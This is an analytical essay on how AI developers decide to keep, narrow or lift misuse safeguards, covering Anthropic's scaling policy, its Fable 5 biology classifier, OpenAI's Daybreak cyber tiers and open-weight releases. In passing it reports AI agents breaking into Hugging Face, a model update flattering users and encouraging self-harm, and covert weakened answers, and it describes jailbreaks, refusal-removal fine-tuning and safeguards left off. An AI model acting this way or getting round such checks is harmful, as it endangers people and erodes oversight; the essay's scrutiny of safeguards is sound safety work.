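Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has had a Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) allowed the company to deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below a set threshold that baseline protections, called ASL-2 (AI Safety Level 2), were sufficient. Anthropic could also deploy a model over the threshold if it had put stricter ASL-3 protections in place and confirmed that the model was well short of the next threshold. AI Safety Levels depend on what a model can do, unlike aviation's assurance levels, which depend on how bad a failure would be.

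The threshold that led to Anthropic's classifiers concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Anthropic judged that help against what the same person could do with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year.

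To deploy a model without ASL-3 protections, Anthropic had to show that it had identified the main threats, that tests gave strong evidence the model lacked the necessary skills, and that an attacker with realistic resources could not draw those skills out. The testers had to use versions of the model without safety training, because that training might hide what the model could do. Testing this way avoids the flaw in the Therac-20's record, which reflected the software and its interlocks together. If Anthropic could not make the case, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

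Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution when it released the model in May 2025. It had not determined whether the model needed them, though it had ruled out that need for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. The protections included classifiers that block a narrow class of weapons-related material. In its announcement, Anthropic reserved the right to "remove or adjust" the protections, but only after concluding that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold for requiring them.

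The condition is about the model's capabilities, so a year in which the classifiers caught every attack would not have met it.

The 2025 policy also let Anthropic give trusted users a version with reduced safeguards if other controls, such as vetting and monitoring, provided equivalent assurance. For everyone else, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) had to re-approve the ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year.

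### Why the finding is hard to reach

By February 2026, Anthropic (2026) had found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to resolve this, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

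Suppose that 5% of untrained people can complete a laboratory procedure with a search engine, and that a model would raise this to 10%. A trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the usual significance level. With 50 people in each group, it would usually find no clear difference, and it would be a serious mistake for a company to take that result as proof of safety.

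A developer can therefore add a safeguard when it is unsure whether the model needs one, but under the 2025 rules it could remove the safeguard only once it was sure the model didn't. That seems right for weapons that could kill very large numbers of people. But a precaution adopted under uncertainty may become permanent, and keep producing false positives, even if the model never needed it.

### What version 3 changed

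Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and had amended it four times by July. The rewrite separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company had concluded that it might be unable to meet the requirements of the higher safety levels alone.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) puts known types of chemical and biological weapons in the first group. For models that could significantly help a person with basic training produce them, the company promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, including classifiers at least as robust as its original ones. The details may change as long as the measures stay "equally or more robust", so Anthropic may replace a classifier but not simply drop it.

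"Robust" is open to interpretation. A new classifier could be harder to defeat than the old one but cover fewer subjects, leaving no barrier for an attacker working on a dropped subject. This matters because Anthropic has since narrowed a filter, cutting the biology blocks on its Claude Fable 5 model by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

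The new policy also requires Risk Reports every three to six months. Anthropic must either keep the safeguards described in the latest report or record noteworthy changes, usually in the next one. It must also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. The policy does not require advance notice of changes. Each report describes the company's position as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so a change made just after that date could go unreported for about seven months.

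Anthropic can also avoid a future safeguard by moving the threshold that would trigger it. In May 2026, it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) explains that the threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers and now covers those that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic assesses that its models may significantly help relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold. It said the new wording better matches the threat it is worried about. That may be true, since a team that already has a leading specialist gains little from a second one. But Anthropic changed the threshold when its models might have met the old one, so an outsider would want to see the evidence for the new wording as well as the result of the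 assessment.

### Who reviews the decision

Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and make the final decision on whether the safeguards are adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission. In 2025, they had to inform both before a deployment. The board must approve changes to the policy, after consulting the Trust.

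An April 2026 amendment allowed the Trust to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewer. By mid-August it had not demanded one, according to The Next Web. Without such a demand, the policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. A model is highly capable if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic defines mainly as AI's own contribution doubling the rate of AI progress.

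It is unclear whether that condition now applies. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November 2026, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build. A day earlier, the company had written, with uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The rule on outside review refers to models, and Anthropic has not identified one that meets the threshold.

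Anthropic has invited outside reviews anyway. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk from automated research. In its review of the August edition, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Such reviews give the public an informed second opinion, but under the policy Anthropic does not need the reviewer's agreement to proceed.

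### A filter that nobody decided to lift

All these procedures depend on the company knowing when a safeguard is off. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) disclosed that, without the company's knowledge, its biological-weapons classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors converse with the models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging.

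Anthropic later used one of its models to search everything the contractors and staff had typed. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from exercises that deliberately tested the model. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring about what happened, although the search would have missed any misuse the model failed to flag. The process is more worrying, because the February report had rated the risk as very low without considering these platforms. Anthropic has since corrected that rating to low, and thinks the discovery makes it more likely that there are other gaps it doesn't know about.

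### When a rival has no comparable safeguard

Labs have also reserved the right to relax safeguards in response to competitors. Under a footnote in Anthropic's 2025 policy, the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so created a serious risk for the world, because Anthropic's own contribution to the total risk would then be small. If it did, it would also have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

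OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a similar clause in its Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025. The framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys a model with "High" capability in areas such as biology. If a rival releases a system that dangerous without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, but it must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also:

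- judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, has no such list of conditions. Before the general release of a model that reaches a critical capability level, a corporate governance body must find the safety case adequate, and the company may later update the safeguards to keep the case adequate. Under the framework, Google DeepMind's adoption of these protocols may also depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. This gives the company more freedom than OpenAI's clause does, because Google DeepMind need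 not confirm a particular release by a rival or keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

A rival's release may reduce how much harm a company's classifier prevents, because blocking a request achieves little if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. That is a legitimate argument about risk, and the company can support it by testing whether the rival's model is as capable and as easy to misuse. The release is not evidence about the company's own model or classifier. In the two-layer formula, it changes neither the rate at which the model would give dangerous help nor the share of dangerous answers that the classifier misses. Losing customers to the rival is a commercial reason to remove the classifier and has no bearing on safety.

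The risk argument becomes dangerous when several companies use it. Suppose five labs have equally capable models, each with a filter that stops 99% of attackers, and each attacker tries one lab at random. If one lab drops its filter, the share of attackers who succeed rises from 1% to about 21%. If attackers instead seek out the unprotected model, nearly all of them succeed, and each of the other four labs can correctly conclude that dropping its own filter would add almost no risk. Once all five have dropped their filters, no single lab can restore protection. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival slows this process, but a lab could still weaken its filter a lot and remain more protective than a competitor with none.

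Version 3 of Anthropic's policy treats the same argument as "marginal risk analysis". If this argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report, which must explain how rivals' capabilities and safeguards affected the assessment. This is a stronger check than the footnote provided. Anthropic also promises to match its competitors' safety in some circumstances, for example if all competitors with highly capable models can make strong safety arguments.

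Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic's rewrite of its policy broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, replies that Anthropic could always revise its commitments and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar ones. The footnote supports this, but it described a case in which a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without adequate safeguards. Anthropic relaxed its promises about future safeguards in anticipation of a situation it feared, in which careful developers pause while others race ahead, but it wrote in the new policy that this situation "has not yet arisen".

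*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research centre GovAI, concludes that admitting such limits is better than keeping commitments Anthropic would not follow in practice. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### What California and the European Union require

Two sets of rules now apply to these decisions. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and places its main duties on large developers of the most advanced models. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code.

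| Event | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer changes its safety framework | It records what changed and why, and gives the EU's AI Office the new version within five business days | If the change is material, it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days |
| The developer changes a model or its safeguards | It updates its Model Report if the change materially undermines the case that the risks are acceptable | It publishes a new transparency report if the model is new or substantially modified |
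| Must anyone outside the company approve? | No | No |

The European rules come closer to covering the removal of a filter. In its Model Report, the developer must justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions in which that justification would fail. If the justification relies on a classifier, switching the classifier off undermines it, and the developer must write a new one. When the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. A company might argue that this deadline does not apply to a classifier because it is separate from the model, but that reading would defeat much of the rule's purpose. The Code also normally requires independent evaluators to take part in the assessment, but gives them no vote on the outcome.

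SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework, so whether it can lift a safeguard depends largely on what it wrote there. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If the developer promised a particular classifier, removing it breaks that promise unless the developer publishes a justified change to the framework. If it promised only "appropriate mitigations", it may be able to lift the classifier without telling anyone. The developer also defines in the framework when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report.

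The framework that is legally binding may not be the one the public knows. For SB 53, OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic likewise has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. The Responsible Scaling Policy's promise to keep "equally or more robust" protections is therefore directly enforceable under SB 53's framework requirement only if the compliance framework repeats it. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, which gives the better-known policies some indirect legal force.

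After a developer lifts a safeguard, the European Commission can still use the AI Act to require it to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. But neither system requires permission beforehand, as California does when a company wants to remove the safety driver from a driverless car.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, would move some way towards that model. It would make developers of the most advanced systems take part in a federal testing programme and bar them from deploying a system if they did not comply. Because the bill focuses on testing systems, its effect on a filter that a company lifts after release is less certain. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also called for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*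 (Amodei, 2026), he argues that AI's risks depend partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. American law still leaves the decision to remove a safeguard almost entirely to developers.

### Assessors inside the labs

In the autumn of 2026, some labs agreed to let outside assessors see their internal work. Such an assessor could check the evidence for lifting a safeguard, including the logs and failed tests that a lab might leave out of its public report.

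Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators inside the company the same access as its employees. For its review of the August Risk Report, METR saw a private version and extensive internal data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any important finding depended on the redacted material. Readers can therefore judge how much of the argument they cannot see.

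OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their own training or oversight. Apollo may explain publicly what limits it worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. Both projects could produce useful evidence about whether a model still needs close monitoring, but they are less relevant to a biology filter,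 which guards against misuse by users.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but also thinks the agreements fall short of the promise. With a fixed scope, a company could lift a safeguard that no assessor had been asked to examine.

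Even with full access, assessors would only investigate and report, and the company would still make the decision. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement may achieve little if the findings have little influence on actual decisions. It proposes that assessors try to verify or disprove specific safety claims made by the developer. Before lifting a filter, a lab could use this method by stating what the model cannot do without the filter and letting the assessors try to disprove that claim.

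## Two relaxed filters: biology on Claude Fable 5 and cybersecurity at OpenAI

Two developers relaxed filters on their most capable public models within three days of each other in August 2026. Anthropic narrowed the biology filter on Claude Fable 5 for all its users. OpenAI exempted approved security professionals from its cybersecurity filter and offered some of them a model trained to refuse less. Both companies published their reasons and some of their evidence.

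### What happens when a classifier fires

A classifier scores requests, answers or both for signs of danger, and it fires when a score passes a limit the developer has chosen. The two-stage production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) adds only about 3.5% to computing costs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity while it writes and can stop an answer partway through. Other automated systems look for suspicious patterns across several conversations.

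When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, a weaker model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. At Fable 5's launch in June 2026, certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry went to Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). This makes a false positive less disruptive than a refusal would, because the user still gets an answer. But it is safe only if the weaker model lacks the dangerous ability, just as a Simplex monitor needs a fallback that engineers can trust. By August the fallback was Opus 5, which is more capable than Opus 4.8, so Anthropic also needed new evidence about the fallback.

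Users also need to know when a safeguard has affected an answer. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Fable 5 at first gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about advanced AI development without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry from researchers, it apologised within about a day and said it would make these limits visible. Visible limits also give the developer better evidence, since users can report a false positive only if they know a safeguard was triggered.

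### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Suppose a model receives a million requests, of which 10 are dangerous. Its classifier blocks 500 requests, which matches the 0.05% refusal rate that *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports for real traffic, and catches 9 of the dangerous ones. The other 491 requests, or 98% of those blocked, are harmless.

This classifier wrongly blocks only about 1 in 2,000 harmless requests, but harmless requests are so common that it still blocks far more of them than dangerous ones. The same effect lowers the share of correct referrals when a clinic tests for an eye disease that few of its patients have. For half of the blocked requests to be dangerous, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate by a factor of about 50.

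The developer can reduce false positives by raising the score at which the classifier blocks a request, but some dangerous requests will then get through. In the example, a higher threshold that cut blocks from 500 to 100 might also cut the number of dangerous requests caught from 9 to 6. Retraining can both reduce false positives and catch more dangerous requests if the new classifier is better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones. A developer that relaxes a filter therefore needs to measure both, because a fall in the number of blocks doesn't show how many dangerous requests got through.

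### How Anthropic rewrote the biology filter

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology queries. The company's tests had found that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help that they could not find elsewhere. Dangerous requests can also look like ordinary research. For example, making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company chose a very broad filter because waiting for a precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

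Users paid for that choice. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task. Over several weeks, Anthropic then revised the filter:

1. It rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules that separate allowed content from blocked content, and described harmless uses in detail.
2. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the new rules.
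3. It produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier.
4. It checked that the new classifier still generally fired on harmful content and on dual-use research, which can serve good or bad ends.

On 7 August Anthropic announced that biology-related fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 would answer many more everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and give clinicians more help. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so professional researchers gained little. The filter therefore still covered more than the narrow class of weapons-related material that Anthropic's original ASL-3 classifiers blocked.

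Anthropic narrowed the biology filter but kept one in place because its evidence showed that Fable 5 could help an attacker. The case for narrowing it was that the old filter blocked too many harmless requests and that the new one could tell them apart from dangerous ones. This argument relied on evidence about the filter and did not depend on Fable 5 having learned to behave well, so the retrained classifier needed its own tests.

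### The missing miss rate

The 85% figure is almost no evidence of how well the new filter blocks dangerous requests. Suppose users send a million biology requests, 100 of them dangerous, and the launch filter blocks 950,000, including all 100. If the new filter blocks 85% fewer requests but still catches all 100 dangerous ones, it blocks 142,500. If it instead lets those 100 through and is otherwise unchanged, it blocks 142,400, a cut of 85.01%, which would also be reported as 85%.

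Anthropic published the size of the reduction, an account of the process, a list of subjects that remain blocked and a diagram of how the boundary moved. For dangerous content, its only result is the statement that the new classifier would "still generally trigger". An outsider who wanted to judge the change would also need to know:

- the share of dangerous requests that the filter missed before and after the change;
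- how many dangerous requests Anthropic tested, and how it chose them;
- how well the new classifier copes with people who disguise their requests;
- what the experts objected to, and whether Anthropic changed the rules in response.

The miss rate matters most. A filter that blocks nearly all biology can miss only harmful requests that it fails to recognise as biology. A narrower filter can also miss harmful requests that it recognises as biology but wrongly classifies as harmless. Narrowing the filter therefore probably raised the miss rate, and the case for the change depends on the increase being small.

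Reviewing a random sample of the newly allowed requests would not settle this. If half of the 100 dangerous requests in the example now get through, they make up roughly 1 in 16,000 of the about 807,500 allowed requests. A reviewer who reads 3,000 of these has about an 83% chance of finding no dangerous ones. Sampling works for a retinal test because missed disease is far more common. Anthropic would instead have to write dangerous requests itself and plant them. If it planted 3,000 and the filter blocked them all, the rule of three would put the filter's miss rate below about 1 in 1,000 for attacks like those.

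Developers have published figures of this kind. Fable 5 returned to the market in July, after a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) had prompted US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a new classifier blocked that jailbreak in over 99% of cases. For biology, OpenAI disclosed that its safeguards caught 93.5% of key prompts from testers attempting six tasks related to new biological threats. OpenAI called this an early result and said it was working to improve it.

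A catch rate of 93.5% means about 1 prompt in 15 gets through. If each rewording had the same independent chance of getting through, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding within ten tries. OpenAI argues that one success is not enough, since an attacker would need repeated help with many steps, and frequent refusals or a ban would get in the way. With a 93.5% catch rate, the attacker would run into about 14 blocks for every answer, which should be easy to notice if the company logs blocked requests. Outsiders can argue about whether 93.5% is good enough because OpenAI published it. Anthropic could have given a comparable figure for the August change without revealing which prompts got through.

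### OpenAI's access tiers

Cybersecurity has the same ambiguity as biology. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer fixing a product or from a thief with a stolen copy. Since the words are identical, a better classifier cannot tell the two apart. OpenAI decided to check the person as well, and began giving approved users more permissive access.

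By May OpenAI had three levels of access, which *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates with sample requests. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write code demonstrating a published software flaw, while the version for approved defenders wrote it. The defenders' version refused to try that code on a live target, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model trained to be more permissive, complied. Safeguards for approved defenders still blocked malicious activity such as stealing credentials and attacking other people's systems.

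GPT-5.6, released that summer, had stricter filters. OpenAI reported that the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship, blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, and acknowledged that they could hinder harmless users. On 10 August it reorganised the exemptions into two tiers under a programme called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without its "system-level" guardrails, the safeguards outside the model that screen cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for security work, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber.

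OpenAI also published how often each version responds to advanced requests, such as those for help bypassing a login or chaining exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws).

| Model | Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General, guardrails on | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue, guardrails removed | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

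### What the first two rates suggest

The top two rows compare the same model with and without its safeguard, as Yang and colleagues did with their simulated robot. Of these 200 requests, GPT-5.6 Sol completes three with the guardrails on and four with them off. Even with them off, the model refuses the other 196, so on this test nearly all refusals come from training and the guardrails add very little.

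Even that small difference may be chance. OpenAI does not give the number of requests. If the two figures came from separate samples, each sample would need more than 5,000 requests to clearly distinguish a gap of half a percentage point from chance. The test also does not measure what defenders gain from Blue. They wanted the guardrails off because the guardrails interrupt ordinary defensive work, but the test uses requests that the model mostly refuses anyway.

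The test does not show that the guardrails are unnecessary for the public. As far as OpenAI describes it, the test counts how often a model responds to a set of requests, and nobody tries to get round a refusal. A determined attacker rewords the request, splits it into innocent-looking pieces or invents an employer who has authorised the work, and keeps going until the model complies. The guardrails matter most for requests that have already got past the model's training. At a 98% refusal rate, only four requests in 200 do so, which is too few to measure the guardrails' miss rate, and an attacker's requests would be of a different kind.

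The bottom two rows show how easily a developer can train refusals away. OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber on GPT-5.6 Sol, and further training raised the completion rate from 2% to 95%. Some of that training improved the model's skills, but GPT-5.6 Sol already had much of the ability. It did best on one test of building exploits under the standard step limit, and it wrote better vulnerability reports than the specialised model. GPT-5.6 Sol's 98% refusal rate is therefore evidence of how it tends to respond to requests, and should not reassure anyone that it lacks the ability to carry them out.

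OpenAI justified removing the guardrails by the identity of the users and by an assessment that GPT-5.6-Cyber had "High" but not "Critical" ability under its Preparedness Framework. It did not cite good behaviour in training. It released the model before publishing the system card with further evaluations. Three days earlier it had delayed another model, Astra, because it could not rule out Critical ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* points out that the two decisions are consistent, because the framework sets limits on capability and does not govern access.

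### Vetting people instead of filtering requests

OpenAI controls access to Daybreak through identity checks, account security, monitoring, restrictions on use and legal attestations. From September it also required individual users to have hardware security keys, which make it much harder to take over an account with a stolen password.

Vetting can use facts unavailable to a classifier, such as where a person works and whether a client has authorised a test. But one check then covers thousands of requests, so a mistake does more harm. Suppose that 20 attackers apply alongside 10,000 genuine defenders, and that vetting turns away 95% of the attackers, which still lets one in. If that attacker made plainly worded requests of the kind in OpenAI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol would refuse nearly all of them under ordinary access but complete 95% of them with Daybreak Red.

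The risk also grows with the number of approved users. If each account has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stolen or misused in a year, OpenAI faces about a 10% chance of at least one incident with 100 accounts, and should expect about ten incidents with 10,000. OpenAI is expanding the programme quickly. In September it committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that companies such as Accenture, IBM and Cisco can also build the models into their own products and services. OpenAI may then have vetted the supplier but know little about the supplier's customers.

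Vetting can be weak when nobody tests it, as Anthropic found on its contractor platforms. Outside vendors screened the platforms' users while the biological-weapons classifiers there were off. The Next Web reports that Anthropic later found many of these vendors could not have stopped even the less advanced attackers it plans for, and that such an attacker could probably have got a job testing the models for weaknesses. Developers test classifiers by planting dangerous requests, and they could test vetting similarly, by sending in fake applicants and counting how many are accepted. OpenAI's announcement gives no such figure for Daybreak.

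Vetting users also does not protect against the model's own mistakes. An honest security tester can still lose control of an agent, which may then attack the wrong server. OpenAI acknowledges that reducing a model's safeguards adds risks from both misuse and misalignment (the model pursuing something its user did not intend). Earlier in the summer, its own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved. OpenAI advises Daybreak users to run the models in isolated environments and specify which systems they may touch. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained its next security model, released in November, to stay within the limits that researchers set. Anthropic also tightened its terms after incidents in outside companies' test environments. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* asks every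 organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to a set of best practices.

Vetting works better alongside a filter than in place of one. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives selected institutions more detailed answers on dual-use biology after considering their biosafety, security and intended use, but its models still block content associated with weapons. This provides a second check on the most dangerous requests if an attacker gets through the vetting. In Daybreak Blue, the model's trained refusals provide a similar check. Daybreak Red gives up most of that protection as well, so it depends far more on vetting and monitoring.

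### How much a false positive costs

Users have a strong case in cybersecurity, where a blocked request can leave a system open to attack. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio said that Hugging Face's responders had been unable to use frontier models during the break-in. When the US government restricted Fable 5, about 100 security researchers signed an open letter arguing that the ban took the best models from defenders without removing any real risk. OpenAI also argues that attackers will soon have capable models from other providers. One of the permissive models, GPT-5.6-Cyber, found two previously unknown flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, which together could let an attacker escape one of its protective barriers. OpenAI reported them, and Google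 issued a fix.

One argument against relaxing the filters is that some users are dangerous. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and commercial spyware vendors, and finds that sophisticated attackers continuously test the company's safeguards. According to the broadcaster WDBO, one case involved a request for help making a virus more harmful. These cases don't show how many more dangerous requests would succeed under a narrower filter.

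Littlewood and Rushby's method of multiplying each harm's rate by its severity helps explain why the two fields need different filters. The classifier in the base-rate example blocks about 55 harmless requests for every dangerous one it stops. If the dangerous request could lead to an epidemic, the 55 mistaken blocks do little harm by comparison, particularly when the harmless users still get an answer from a weaker model. If the dangerous request is to demonstrate a published flaw that a skilled attacker could exploit anyway, delaying 55 defenders may well do more harm than helping one attacker.

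By this reasoning, letting Fable 5 explain a blood test was an easy decision, if the new filter can recognise a weapons question disguised as a medical one. Virology is much harder, because the people with the best reasons to ask are also asking for the most dangerous material. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* confirms that Fable models still block professional biology and drug development. The company is working with the US government to set up an access programme for life scientists, and has enrolled the first participants. It too is turning to vetting where a filter cannot tell users apart.

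## Open-weight models released without deployment filters

Anthropic can widen Fable 5's biology filter again, and OpenAI can close a Daybreak account. A developer loses both options when it publishes a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download an open-weight model, modify it and run it on their own computers. The developer can include a filter, but users can switch it off. The decision to publish is therefore irreversible and rests almost entirely on evidence gathered beforehand.

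### After the download

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. In August it published the weights of gpt-oss, and people now download the larger version more than 3 million times a month. If gpt-oss had a similar fault, OpenAI could publish a better model, but the existing copies would keep the fault.

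Suppose a release makes one serious misuse possible each month. A company that runs the model on its own servers might notice after two months and restore its filter, so the mistake would allow two misuses. With open weights, the same mistake would allow 36 misuses over three years. The developer might not hear of any of them because it has no logs.

Publishing weights also lets attackers make the model itself more dangerous. Switching off a filter doesn't change the model's own error rate, but fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) can raise it. A developer that tests only the model it plans to release will therefore underestimate the risk.

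The developer can defend the release by claiming that the model cannot do serious harm, that it will not, or that it adds little to what attackers already have. The second claim is the weakest. The usual evidence for it is a high refusal rate, but Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Only one person has to do this, because everyone else can download the result.

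### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse dangerous requests. Its researchers expected attackers to undo this training, so they undid it themselves before the release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who has technical experts, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but could not build a similar model from scratch.

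They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. They then trained it on specialist questions and web browsing for biology, and on 264 challenges from hacking contests for cybersecurity. They compared the results with three open models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below the "High" threshold in its Preparedness Framework.

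The biology training had a large effect. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat the human expert baseline. The fine-tuned model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1.

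The cybersecurity training achieved little. The model's scores stayed below o3's, and neither model could complete any of the attacks on simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools, which training on a few hundred hacking exercises did not fix.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available in open models, without substantially advancing them. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

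The test is much better evidence than a refusal rate, because it measures what a well-funded attacker might achieve. But it can only show that one team did not find a way to make the model more dangerous. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used limited training data and simple tools. They also did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data. A better attack could produce a more capable model, so the results support an estimate of the worst case but do not set an upper limit on it.

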